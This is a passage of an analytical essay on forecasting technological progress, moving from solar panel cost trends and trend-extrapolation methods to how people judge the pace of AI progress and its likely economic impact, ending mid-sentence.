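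Newer forecasts are better but probably still too pessimistic. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, reviews 40 studies published since 2020. The studies' average projections for the cost of large solar plants in 2050 ranged from $160 to $630 per kilowatt. The paper puts the actual cost in 2023 at $500, which would mean that most of the expected progress happened 27 years early. Dardour and colleagues, however, give a global average of $667 for 2025, slightly above the whole range. By their figures, costs have only just come close to the most pessimistic projections.

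Extending the recent trend could now lead to the opposite mistake, overestimating how much prices will fall. Panel prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built so many factories that they were selling close to cost. If the cost of solar installations kept falling by 15% a year, it would drop another 80% in ten years, whereas Dardour and colleagues expect a drop of about 40% by 2035.

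### What made solar panels cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues wanted to know which changes had lowered the cost of silicon solar panels from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012. They wrote an equation that adds up the costs of silicon, other materials and running the factory, then divides by the power of the panels that work. With data for 1980, 2001 and 2012, they could calculate how much each change had saved:

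| Cause of the fall in cost | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower price of silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon in each panel | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger silicon wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% | 7% |
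| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

No single cause accounted for even a quarter of the fall in solar panel costs, and most causes were the result of several changes. For example, engineers made panels more efficient with anti-reflective coatings, textured surfaces and better assembly. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that costs fell steadily because so many things were improving.

These panels used silicon cells throughout this period. Anyone who thought cheap solar power required a new kind of cell would have missed a 27-fold fall in cost. Perovskite cells, a possible successor, were still approaching commercial use in 2026.

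The table doesn't show how large the individual steps were. Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59% of the fall to research and development, 22% to larger scale and 7% to learning through routine production. Some of the research may have produced breakthroughs. The figures start in 1980, so they also leave out the invention of the silicon cell.

The last column is also a poor guide to the future. About $25 of the $28 saved per watt came before 2001, so the total mostly reflects that period. Larger factories account for only 11% of the total, although they were the main cause of the savings after 2001. On a logarithmic scale, the years after 2001 account for 40% of the progress instead of 11%.

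Many of the improvements came from other industries. In *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025) identified 81 innovations since 1970 that helped lower the cost of whole solar installations, from saws that waste less silicon to faster permits, according to Euronews (2025). Most originated outside the solar industry, according to pv magazine. The 2018 study estimated that outside developments caused at most 23% of the fall in panel costs. Both findings can be right, because a count of innovations doesn't measure how much each one saved, and installations include much more than panels. A forecaster who followed only famous solar inventions would have missed many of these changes.

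### Slow starts and quiet periods

Solar cells found their first practical use in 1958, on a satellite. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. Someone who heard about the invention in the 1950s and expected cheap solar electricity within a few years would have been badly wrong, and might then have made the opposite mistake of dismissing the technology.

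In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) argues, like the economist Nathan Rosenberg, that new technologies are usually of little use at first. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Nuclear weapons are his clearest exception, since the Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly. Korzekwa didn't rigorously check the four patterns he proposed, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one was mostly wrong.

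Even a technology that people adopt quickly can look like a failure for years. Energy from solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for three decades. If a technology growing at this rate starts with 0.01% of a country's electricity, and total use stays the same, its share is only 0.4% after ten years but 15% after 20. Most people would notice it only in the second decade, and they might look for a recent breakthrough to explain its seemingly sudden success.

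Experts sometimes overestimate technological progress, as they did with nuclear power. The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, and the cost of nuclear electricity then doubled or tripled. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. We can't tell whether the fame of nuclear power made experts too hopeful.

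Temporary problems can also hide progress. From 2005 to 2008, a shortage of purified silicon raised its price because solar manufacturers had begun to use more of it than the computer-chip industry did. Suppliers built new plants, and by 2012 silicon was cheaper than it had been in 2001. A forecaster who looked only at the shortage years might have thought solar power had reached its limit.

The figures for 2025 are also hard to interpret. According to Dardour and colleagues, the average cost of solar electricity stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour, 89% lower than in 2010. The cost of building a solar plant fell by 6%, but higher financing costs and slightly lower output cancelled out the saving. BloombergNEF, a research firm, found that the cost of solar electricity rose by 6%, though its analyst told PV Tech that the increase "doesn't really matter" for the long term. It is too early to know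 whether she is right. Improvement may be slowing, as IRENA expects, but one flat year is poor evidence that solar technology has stopped improving.

### Forecasting without knowing the inventions

Farmer and Lafond tested whether a simple trend could predict costs without any information about how engineers would lower them. They used the logarithm of cost, *y*, and assumed that it changes each year by a steady amount, μ, plus a random shock, *n*:

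yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

This is a random walk with drift μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. Because the shocks add up, a bad year shifts the whole future path, and costs do not tend to return to the old one. The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average yearly change.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) started with cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For every possible past date, it calculated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with what had happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

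The method can't say exactly what a technology will cost, but it predicts well how wrong its own forecasts are likely to be. The average squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to find the trend. The first term comes from new shocks, and the second from mistakes in estimating the trend. With five past changes, the expression is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead, so the typical error is about 3.2 times as large. With 33 past changes it grows only about 2.4 times. Real squared errors were about twice what the simplest version of the model predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted and actual errors matched well.

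In a 2013 forecast, solar panel costs would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with roughly a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030. The forecasting method also handles a year without progress sensibly. If costs have fallen by 10% a year for 33 years and then stay flat for one, the estimated trend falls only to 9.7%.

Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, although there were fewer of them to test. The tests also used technologies with available data and a record of getting cheaper. Way and colleagues point out that most technologies don't have such a record. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and the cost of capturing and storing carbon dioxide hasn't fallen in 50 years of commercial use. The results are therefore good evidence that steady progress often continues, but they don't show which new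 inventions will start to improve.

### What a smooth trend can hide

Trend forecasts fail when someone finds a much better way of doing the same thing. Korzekwa reports that the performance of long-distance communications, measured as capacity times distance, doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. A forecaster who extended the old trend for 20 years would have predicted a tenfold improvement, but the new rate gives about a thousandfold improvement over the same period.

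He adds that one accelerating curve could fit the whole 150-year record, so forecasters using a better trend might have predicted some of the change. But no trend in conventional explosives would have let them predict the atomic bomb. AI Impacts' wider search suggests that such jumps are uncommon, but forecasters who ignore them may miss the most important events.

Farmer and Lafond's success doesn't refute this objection. Their data include several sudden changes of trend, but most of their records follow one product over a few decades. The record for transistors, for example, begins after the transistor's invention, so it can't show whether a trend in older devices would have predicted the invention.

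A steady trend can depend on a series of breakthroughs. Suppose a technology improves tenfold in ten years and then reaches its limit, just as a second technology takes over and does the same, followed by a third. The performance of the best available device rises smoothly by a factor of a thousand in 30 years. Without the second technology, performance would have stopped at ten times its starting level.

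Singh and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which progress can speed up and level off over short periods while a whole field keeps improving at a fairly constant rate. Battery storage may be a recent example. The cost of a large installation fell by about 95% between 2010 and 2025, while manufacturers largely replaced one lithium-ion chemistry with another. Someone who extends such a smooth trend assumes that new methods will keep arriving, even if they never mention a breakthrough.

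### Ways to make better forecasts

Forecasters who start with a famous invention may pick the measure of progress on which it did best. To avoid this, they can choose a measure before they think about inventions. The choice can change the conclusion, as in the solar figures for 2025, where progress continued by one measure and stopped or reversed by others. But good measures can be hard to find. Farmer and Lafond had to compare the prices of old and new televisions even though the new ones were much better.

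Listing the small contributors can also help, especially by showing where progress could continue. By 2012 about 95% of solar products passed inspection, so eliminating every fault could have cut costs by only 5%. Making panels 25% more efficient would have cut them by 20%. But there is little evidence that such lists make forecasts more accurate. Farmer and Lafond forecast well without one, and Way and colleagues warn that models with many causes can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

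The evidence is better for using base rates, or how fast similar technologies have improved. It includes Farmer and Lafond's thousands of tests. Way and colleagues also mention a 2010 forecast that used only a learning curve and predicted the 2020 cost of solar power far better than any official or model projection they examined from that time. For technologies without a cost record, Singh and colleagues used patent citations to estimate rates of improvement in 1,757 fields. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8% for some network software. They are rough guides, since researchers had measured performance directly in only about 30 fields.

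A forecaster who wants to know what difference a technology will make also has to estimate what would happen without it, including how much its rivals would improve. Suppose solar power costs three times as much as a rival and gets 10% cheaper each year. If the rival's cost stays the same, solar catches up in about 10 years. If the rival gets 5% cheaper each year, solar takes about 20 years.

Estimates of a technology's benefits can depend heavily on what researchers assume would have happened without it. Dardour and colleagues estimate that renewable energy saved $480 billion in fossil fuel costs in 2025, assuming that countries would otherwise have burned more coal and gas in their existing proportions. Brazil's share is $32 billion, even though it burns little fossil fuel for electricity, because they assume that it would have used coal and gas in place of its many hydroelectric dams.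 The total doesn't subtract the cost of building the renewable plants.

Finally, forecasters should predict capability and adoption separately. Otherwise a forecast can be wrong about one and right about the other without anybody noticing. Resources for the Future checked three decades of projections for five renewable technologies, comparing projected costs and shares of electricity production with the actual figures. It concluded that the technologies' lack of commercial success was largely due to outside circumstances. Someone who looked only at market share could have mistaken weak adoption for a lack of technical progress.

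The two forecasts must still be consistent with each other, because adoption can improve a technology. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies encouraging people to buy solar power led to about 60% of the fall in panel costs, by giving companies a reason to do research and build larger factories. To account for this effect, Way and colleagues first specify different amounts of solar power that people might install, then forecast the cost for each. If a forecast is wrong, they can check whether they misjudged the technology or how many people would use it.

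## How people judge the pace of AI progress

People often judge AI progress by how impressive the latest model seems, because AI has no simple measure like the price of a solar panel, which anyone can use to check a forecast of solar costs. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people decided that progress had slowed. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article published on the day of the release, described a shift "from giant leaps to incremental gains" as a defining feature of the industry.

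### Why GPT-5 seemed like a small step

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3. One measure it used was the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. GPT-4 came out about 33 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 29 months after GPT-4, so by this measure progress hadn't slowed, with the horizon doubling about every six months in both periods.

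But few people went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because OpenAI released at least half a dozen other models in between. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these time horizons:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

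By these figures, which differ somewhat from Epoch's, GPT-5's horizon was 45 times GPT-4's but only 4.5 times o1's. On a logarithmic scale, 60% of the gain had come by the time of o1. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, GPT-5 would have been just as good but would have looked like as large a leap as GPT-4.

Suppose a company makes its model three times as good over two years. It can release the whole gain at once, or it can release eight improvements of 15% each, since

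1.15⁸ ≈ 3.06

Users of the single release can compare it with a model that was a third as good, while users of the frequent releases compare each model with the last one. A 15% improvement is hard to notice when the quality of a model's answers already varies from day to day. As with cars and phones, people who skipped several versions are the most likely to notice the total improvement.

Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by showing people the same gain delivered in one release and spread over eight, and GPT-5 disappointed people for other reasons too. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the "router", which chose which version of the model would answer, failed immediately. OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning, and had to restore them for paying users. Wildeford's *GPT-5* found the model roughly level with rivals from Google and xAI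 on a test of doctoral-level science. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributes the talk of a "wall" to people's expectations. GPT-3.5 hadn't been useful for much beyond proving the concept, so it was easy for GPT-4 to improve on it.

Epoch's comparison is also imperfect. For its other measures, Epoch picked tests that were popular at the time and that the previous model had struggled with, which makes a large gain more likely for both models. Epoch had to do something like this because by 2025 the tests that GPT-3 could partly pass were too easy to distinguish new models.

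Small improvements can also feel sudden. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that two models from late 2025 had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which they could solve much harder coding problems. The Transcript Desk, in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, reports a similar explanation from an OpenAI researcher, who says that progress feels sudden when reliability passes the point where a tool becomes useful. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model must get all of them right:

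98% reliable at each step: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36
99.5% reliable at each step: 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

A gain of 1.5 percentage points per step turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. Someone who tried the model before and after might look for a breakthrough that may not have happened.

The prediction that progress would hit a wall was wrong. By 2026 the best time horizon had reached about 16 hours, a figure that even the AI critic Gary Marcus accepts for the sake of argument in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The latest numbers are rough because models now solve nearly all the tasks that METR had prepared. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

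Reactions to new models remain mixed. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, Willison (2026) noted complaints that it communicated confusingly. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged it more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using a rival model. These complaints about the product are reasonable, but they are a poor guide to how fast the underlying technology is improving.

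### What AI progress is made of

AI companies can improve a model in four main ways. They can train it with more computation, find algorithms that give the same performance with less computation, use more or better data, or improve post-training, which covers everything they do after the model has learned to predict text. The most important kind of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked.

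Because these gains multiply, a company that triples its computation and also makes eight algorithmic improvements of 15% gets the benefit of about nine times as much computation. On a logarithmic scale, each source supplies about half of the gain. The extra computation is much easier to see, since it requires new data centres and large purchases of chips. People who hear about the eight improvements may underrate them through exponential growth bias, adding the percentages to get a factor of 2.2 instead of compounding them to get about 3.

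The improvements also tend to have forgettable names. One forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists some that companies have published, including QK-Clip, fill-in-the-middle training and multi-phase learning rate schedules. The comment estimates that Muon, a better way to adjust a model's internal numbers during training, roughly doubles efficiency, about as much as five improvements of 15% combined. Muon is hardly better known than the rest.

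The mix of sources behind AI progress can change without the public noticing. Each numbered GPT model before GPT-5 was about a hundred times as large as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Continuing the old trend might have used half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Companies had found that they could improve models more with the same chips through post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Models had stopped growing, and people who measured progress by size wrongly inferred that progress had stopped too.

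Epoch AI found that, from April 2024, the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast as before. The acceleration roughly coincided with "reasoning models" such as o1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI points out that several things changed within a few months. Companies used more reinforcement learning, and models wrote out their reasoning and used more computation for each answer. These changes can look like a single breakthrough because reasoning models have a name and a date. Another measure, based on coding tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because companies hadn't focused their training on that kind of task.

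### Whether algorithmic progress is diffuse

Older estimates made algorithmic progress look gradual. In 2013 Katja Grace studied chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. She found that better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware did, mostly through incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes her conclusion and notes that she considered these estimates optimistic, partly because researchers pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast.

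A later estimate by Ho and colleagues covered hundreds of language models. Over ten years, computation grew by seven orders of magnitude (a factor of ten million), and better algorithms added the equivalent of more than four (a factor of over ten thousand). On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore supplied a little over a third of the total gain. The estimate doesn't show whether few or many changes to the algorithms produced their share.

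In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trace much of the progress in AI algorithms to a few breakthroughs that help large models far more than small ones. The most important is the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. Changes that help models of every size by the same factor account for only a minor share.

To see why size matters, suppose a new design halves the computation needed for a small model, and saves another factor of two with each tenfold increase in scale. Suppose engineers also find eight improvements of 15% that work equally well at any scale:

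| Scale of training | Gain from new design | Gain from eight small improvements | Design's logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | × 2 | × 3.06 | 38% |
| A million times larger | × 128 | × 3.06 | 81% |

Someone who tested only small models would conclude that progress came mostly from many small improvements, while someone at a large company would conclude that it came mostly from a few large ones. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which old algorithm researchers use for comparison. An old design that scales poorly falls further behind every year as models grow, even if nobody invents anything new.

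This makes it hard to separate the contributions of algorithms and computation. In the example, the design's benefit grew from 2 to 128 only because computation increased a millionfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computation to use them. If that case is close to the truth, the transformer and the data centres share credit as the laser and glass fibre do.

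The best evidence that progress is spread across many contributions comes from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) reports that 36 people set 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026. Every model had to reach the same level of performance, so the contest measures only efficiency. But the steps weren't equal. The Muon optimizer arrived with the third record, and at least one other deep idea came as late as the 58th.

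METR warns that the contest shows only ideas that worked, and that training a model with 124 million parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) may have little in common with training one that has hundreds of billions. The second problem is serious for our question because, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, small improvements will seem most important in small models. The contest also started from a transformer, so it leaves out the largest change, the invention of the transformer, just as the cost records for rayon left out the invention of rayon.

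### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this question on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson argued from economic history that innovation mostly comes from many small contributions by people and firms who copy and trade with one another, so no single group stays far ahead for long. He expected AI to develop similarly. He thought a machine that can do many things needs a lot of knowledge and many particular skills, and he doubted that a few insights into its overall design could replace them.

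Yudkowsky argued that a modest change in the design of a mind can hugely increase what it can do. His evidence was that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and share a fairly recent ancestor, but only humans have built rockets. A few deep insights might therefore be enough to build a powerful AI. Such an AI could improve its own design and use its greater ability to find further improvements, so one small team might suddenly leap ahead of everyone else.

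Yudkowsky's view of AI design has held up better than Hanson's. Hanson had defended Cyc, a project whose staff wrote out common knowledge for a computer by hand. Modern models instead learn through one general process. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the industry's many techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text. Hanson could fairly reply that the models still got their knowledge from text, which contains the small contributions of millions of people.

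Hanson was more accurate about how progress would spread. No small team has leapt ahead, and large companies often get similar results at about the same time. Even the speed-up that came with reasoning models may have happened at more than one company. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted the same method later.

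Yudkowsky's feedback loop may have started, though slowly. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes an investigation of Anthropic in which METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The public could easily have missed the acceleration because important evidence came from models Anthropic hadn't released.

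Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less than half the credit, because Anthropic would also have increased the computation it used for experiments. He uses this model:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computation^0.45

In this model, if AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, research speeds up by a factor of only about 1.46 (2^0.55). To double its research speed, a company also has to double its computation. The feedback from AI research therefore depends on how fast companies can build data centres, which fits Hanson's picture of gradual progress better than it fits a sudden leap. But the evidence covers only a year or so, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

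### Pretraining loss

Pachocki's article also made public a measure that companies usually keep private. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, shows how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

OpenAI measured its models' loss, or prediction error, on tokens (words or parts of words) from its own computer code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% (e^−0.99). GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, or 40%. At a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Few people would guess that a rise from 40% to 47% could matter so much. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

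Small gains matter partly because some of the code is impossible to predict. If the lowest possible loss were 0.6, for example, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable loss. Nobody knows the true minimum, but Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but would take one year at the new rate.

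This apparent breakthrough may be a collection of smaller improvements. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only in small part to automation. In a forum comment, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research reached its models at once. If so, the long gap between successful pretraining runs made many gains look like one jump, whereas with GPT-5, frequent releases had spread out the gains from post-training until they looked small.

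Some of the pattern could be measurement error. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the graph may understate progress from that time. But this change came almost two years before loss began to fall quickly, so it is unlikely to explain the acceleration.

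Loss misses a great deal too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing its own loss curve and warning that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
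|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, but capability scores rose by 22 points across the three models. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Someone tracking only loss would have seen almost no progress at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, when Epoch saw progress accelerate.

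In 2026 the mismatch between the two kinds of measure reversed, as loss began to fall much faster while the capability indices stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. For example, a better base model might gain less from extra reasoning, so its test scores would rise less than expected from its loss.

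### Peak performance and consistency

Announcements usually report the hardest task a model has done, but users also care about how often it fails at easy tasks. Even a low failure rate matters to someone who uses a model many times a day.

Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes fall at random, the chance that it gets the same question right five times in a row is

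0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

If an AI model always failed the same 3% of questions, asking them again would make no difference, and users could learn which questions to avoid. Unpredictable mistakes are more troublesome because someone has to check every answer.

The usual time horizons don't measure this kind of reliability. Marcus, who considers reliability the key problem with generative AI, objects that 50% success is a low bar, that horizons are much shorter at 80%, and that there are no figures for 95% or 99%. Code that passes a test may also not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* describes a study which found that maintainers of real software projects would reject about half of the code by recent AI agents that had passed a standard test.

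Ramez Naam, whose solar forecast turned out to be too cautious, thinks people are now too impressed by AI benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses records of how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Five months is a short period, and real work is harder to score than a test. But a benchmark needs tasks with clear right answers, and much office work doesn't have them. A model may therefore seem to improve faster to people who read about its test scores than to people who have to check its work.

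## How people judge whether AI will be transformative

Measuring AI models perfectly would not be enough to predict what better models will do to the world. AI would be transformative if it changed the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People often argue about whether it will by naming inventions. A sceptic says AI has produced nothing comparable to penicillin, and an enthusiast replies that it will cure cancer. Visibility bias could therefore make people expect too little or too much from AI.

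The absence of a breakthrough like penicillin is a weak argument against AI being transformative. Penicillin itself had cured almost nobody by 1938, a decade after Fleming noticed the mould. A technology can also matter a great deal without producing any discoveries, if it makes millions of ordinary tasks slightly quicker.

"AI will cure cancer" has a different fault, which is that a cure wouldn't tell us whether AI would also make houses, food and energy cheaper. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* criticizes the heads of several AI companies for putting research first without a rigorous economic argument. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has talked about curing all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI's effect on science to "surpass everything else". The criticism is fair if these executives are predicting economic growth. But they may just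 think that health matters more than output, in which case a cure for cancer would be a good example.

### Share times saving

Economists have a simple rule for comparing a dramatic gain in one small industry with a dull gain in many large ones:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy affected × cost saving

Suppose AI cuts the cost of some kind of laboratory work by 90%, and that work makes up 0.1% of the economy. Suppose it also saves 5% on office work that makes up 30%:

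laboratory work: 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.09%
office work: 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%

Out of every $1,000 that people spend, the laboratory saving frees 90 cents and the office saving frees $15, about 17 times as much. Yet only the laboratory saving would make a good news story.

People disagree about what to put into the rule. Daron Acemoglu used it to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that he expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, productivity would rise by less than 1% under the first estimate and by about 7% under the second.

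Penicillin shows one way the rule can fail. At ten cents per 100,000 units, all the penicillin that American companies made in 1949 was worth about $133 million, or roughly 0.05% of the country's output. By the rule, making it free would have raised productivity by 0.05%. That may be right for output, but it includes almost none of the drug's benefit to the people it kept alive.

The rule is also a first-order approximation, so it works best for small savings. If AI made half of all work free, the result would depend on whether the people who used to do it could do other useful work. The rule also doesn't account for how long a saving takes to spread, so one that takes forty years to reach every office still counts as 1.5%.

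The most important exception for AI is an invention that speeds up research. Suppose research makes up 3% of the economy and AI halves its cost. The rule gives a gain of 1.5%, and if companies simply spent less on research, that would be about right. But suppose they keep spending the same amount and get twice as much research. Epoch AI estimates that research adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. If twice as much research adds twice as much, then after 30 years the economy is larger by a factor of

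1.004³⁰ ≈ 1.13

That is a gain of 13%, and it keeps growing. Doubling research probably wouldn't double its results, because ideas tend to get harder to find. Still, anyone who applied the rule to an AI scientist could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the boldest version of the research argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they say they think AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

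Their argument starts from the supply of human researchers, which grows only about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the number of chips available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold, so companies could run about 25 times as many copies each year as the year before. Suppose AI systems come to do as much research as all human researchers combined. If each group's effort counts as 1, the total would grow from 2 to about 26 in a year.

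More effort doesn't bring progress in proportion. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and the easiest discoveries come first. After allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. In their conservative scenario, where companies can't train with any more computation and AI doesn't speed up its own development, effort grows ten-million-fold. (A later passage gives the low estimate as ten billion, but either figure is far above 600.)

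Their list of what people achieved between 1925 and 2025 includes penicillin, oral contraceptives, the atomic bomb, the internet and jet aircraft. They ask readers to imagine all of it happening in ten years. The list leaves out nearly everything that earlier sections described as diffuse improvement, such as deep tanks, safer pills and better-run refineries. But it does include tractors and synthetic fertiliser, which farmers already had in 1925, so those must be there because people later improved them or used far more of them.

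The argument's calculation about research effort would be the same without the list of inventions, but the list affects what readers think they are being promised. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the objection that experiments take time by pointing out that progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could happen even with no progress in medicine. A reader who has just imagined a new penicillin every few months might be surprised that this would count as a century of progress.

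Penicillin's history suggests which delays AI could remove. About fifteen and a half years passed between Fleming's holiday and Pfizer's first large deep-tank plant, so at ten times the speed it would have taken about 19 months. For most of the first eleven years hardly anyone was trying to turn the mould into a drug, and a vast supply of researchers could have fixed that. It is harder to see how they could have shortened the next five years as much, because people had to grow mould, treat patients and build factories.

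MacAskill and Moorhouse reasonably reply that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, replace some of them with simulations, and eventually run the rest with robots. They could also learn many fields at once, which no human can. To be cautious, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in effort from 600-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still well below their forecast. But perhaps no amount of extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, in which case raising the multiple doesn't help.

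### Research or everything else

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI think that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work. They note that American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research contributed about 0.2 points of this and public research about the same, so research explains only about 20% of the growth. About half came from workers having more equipment and buildings, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so anyone who could automate either would seem to gain far more from automating labour in general.

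This is a good correction to stories in which all progress comes from laboratories, but the 20% may be too low for the reason that made the laser hard to score. It measures research's direct share of the gain, not what research made possible. Firms invest in more equipment partly because someone has invented equipment worth buying. In the standard growth model, a point of productivity growth eventually leads to more than one point of growth in output per worker, because it also encourages investment. With labour's weight in production at 0.6, the figure Epoch uses, research would get

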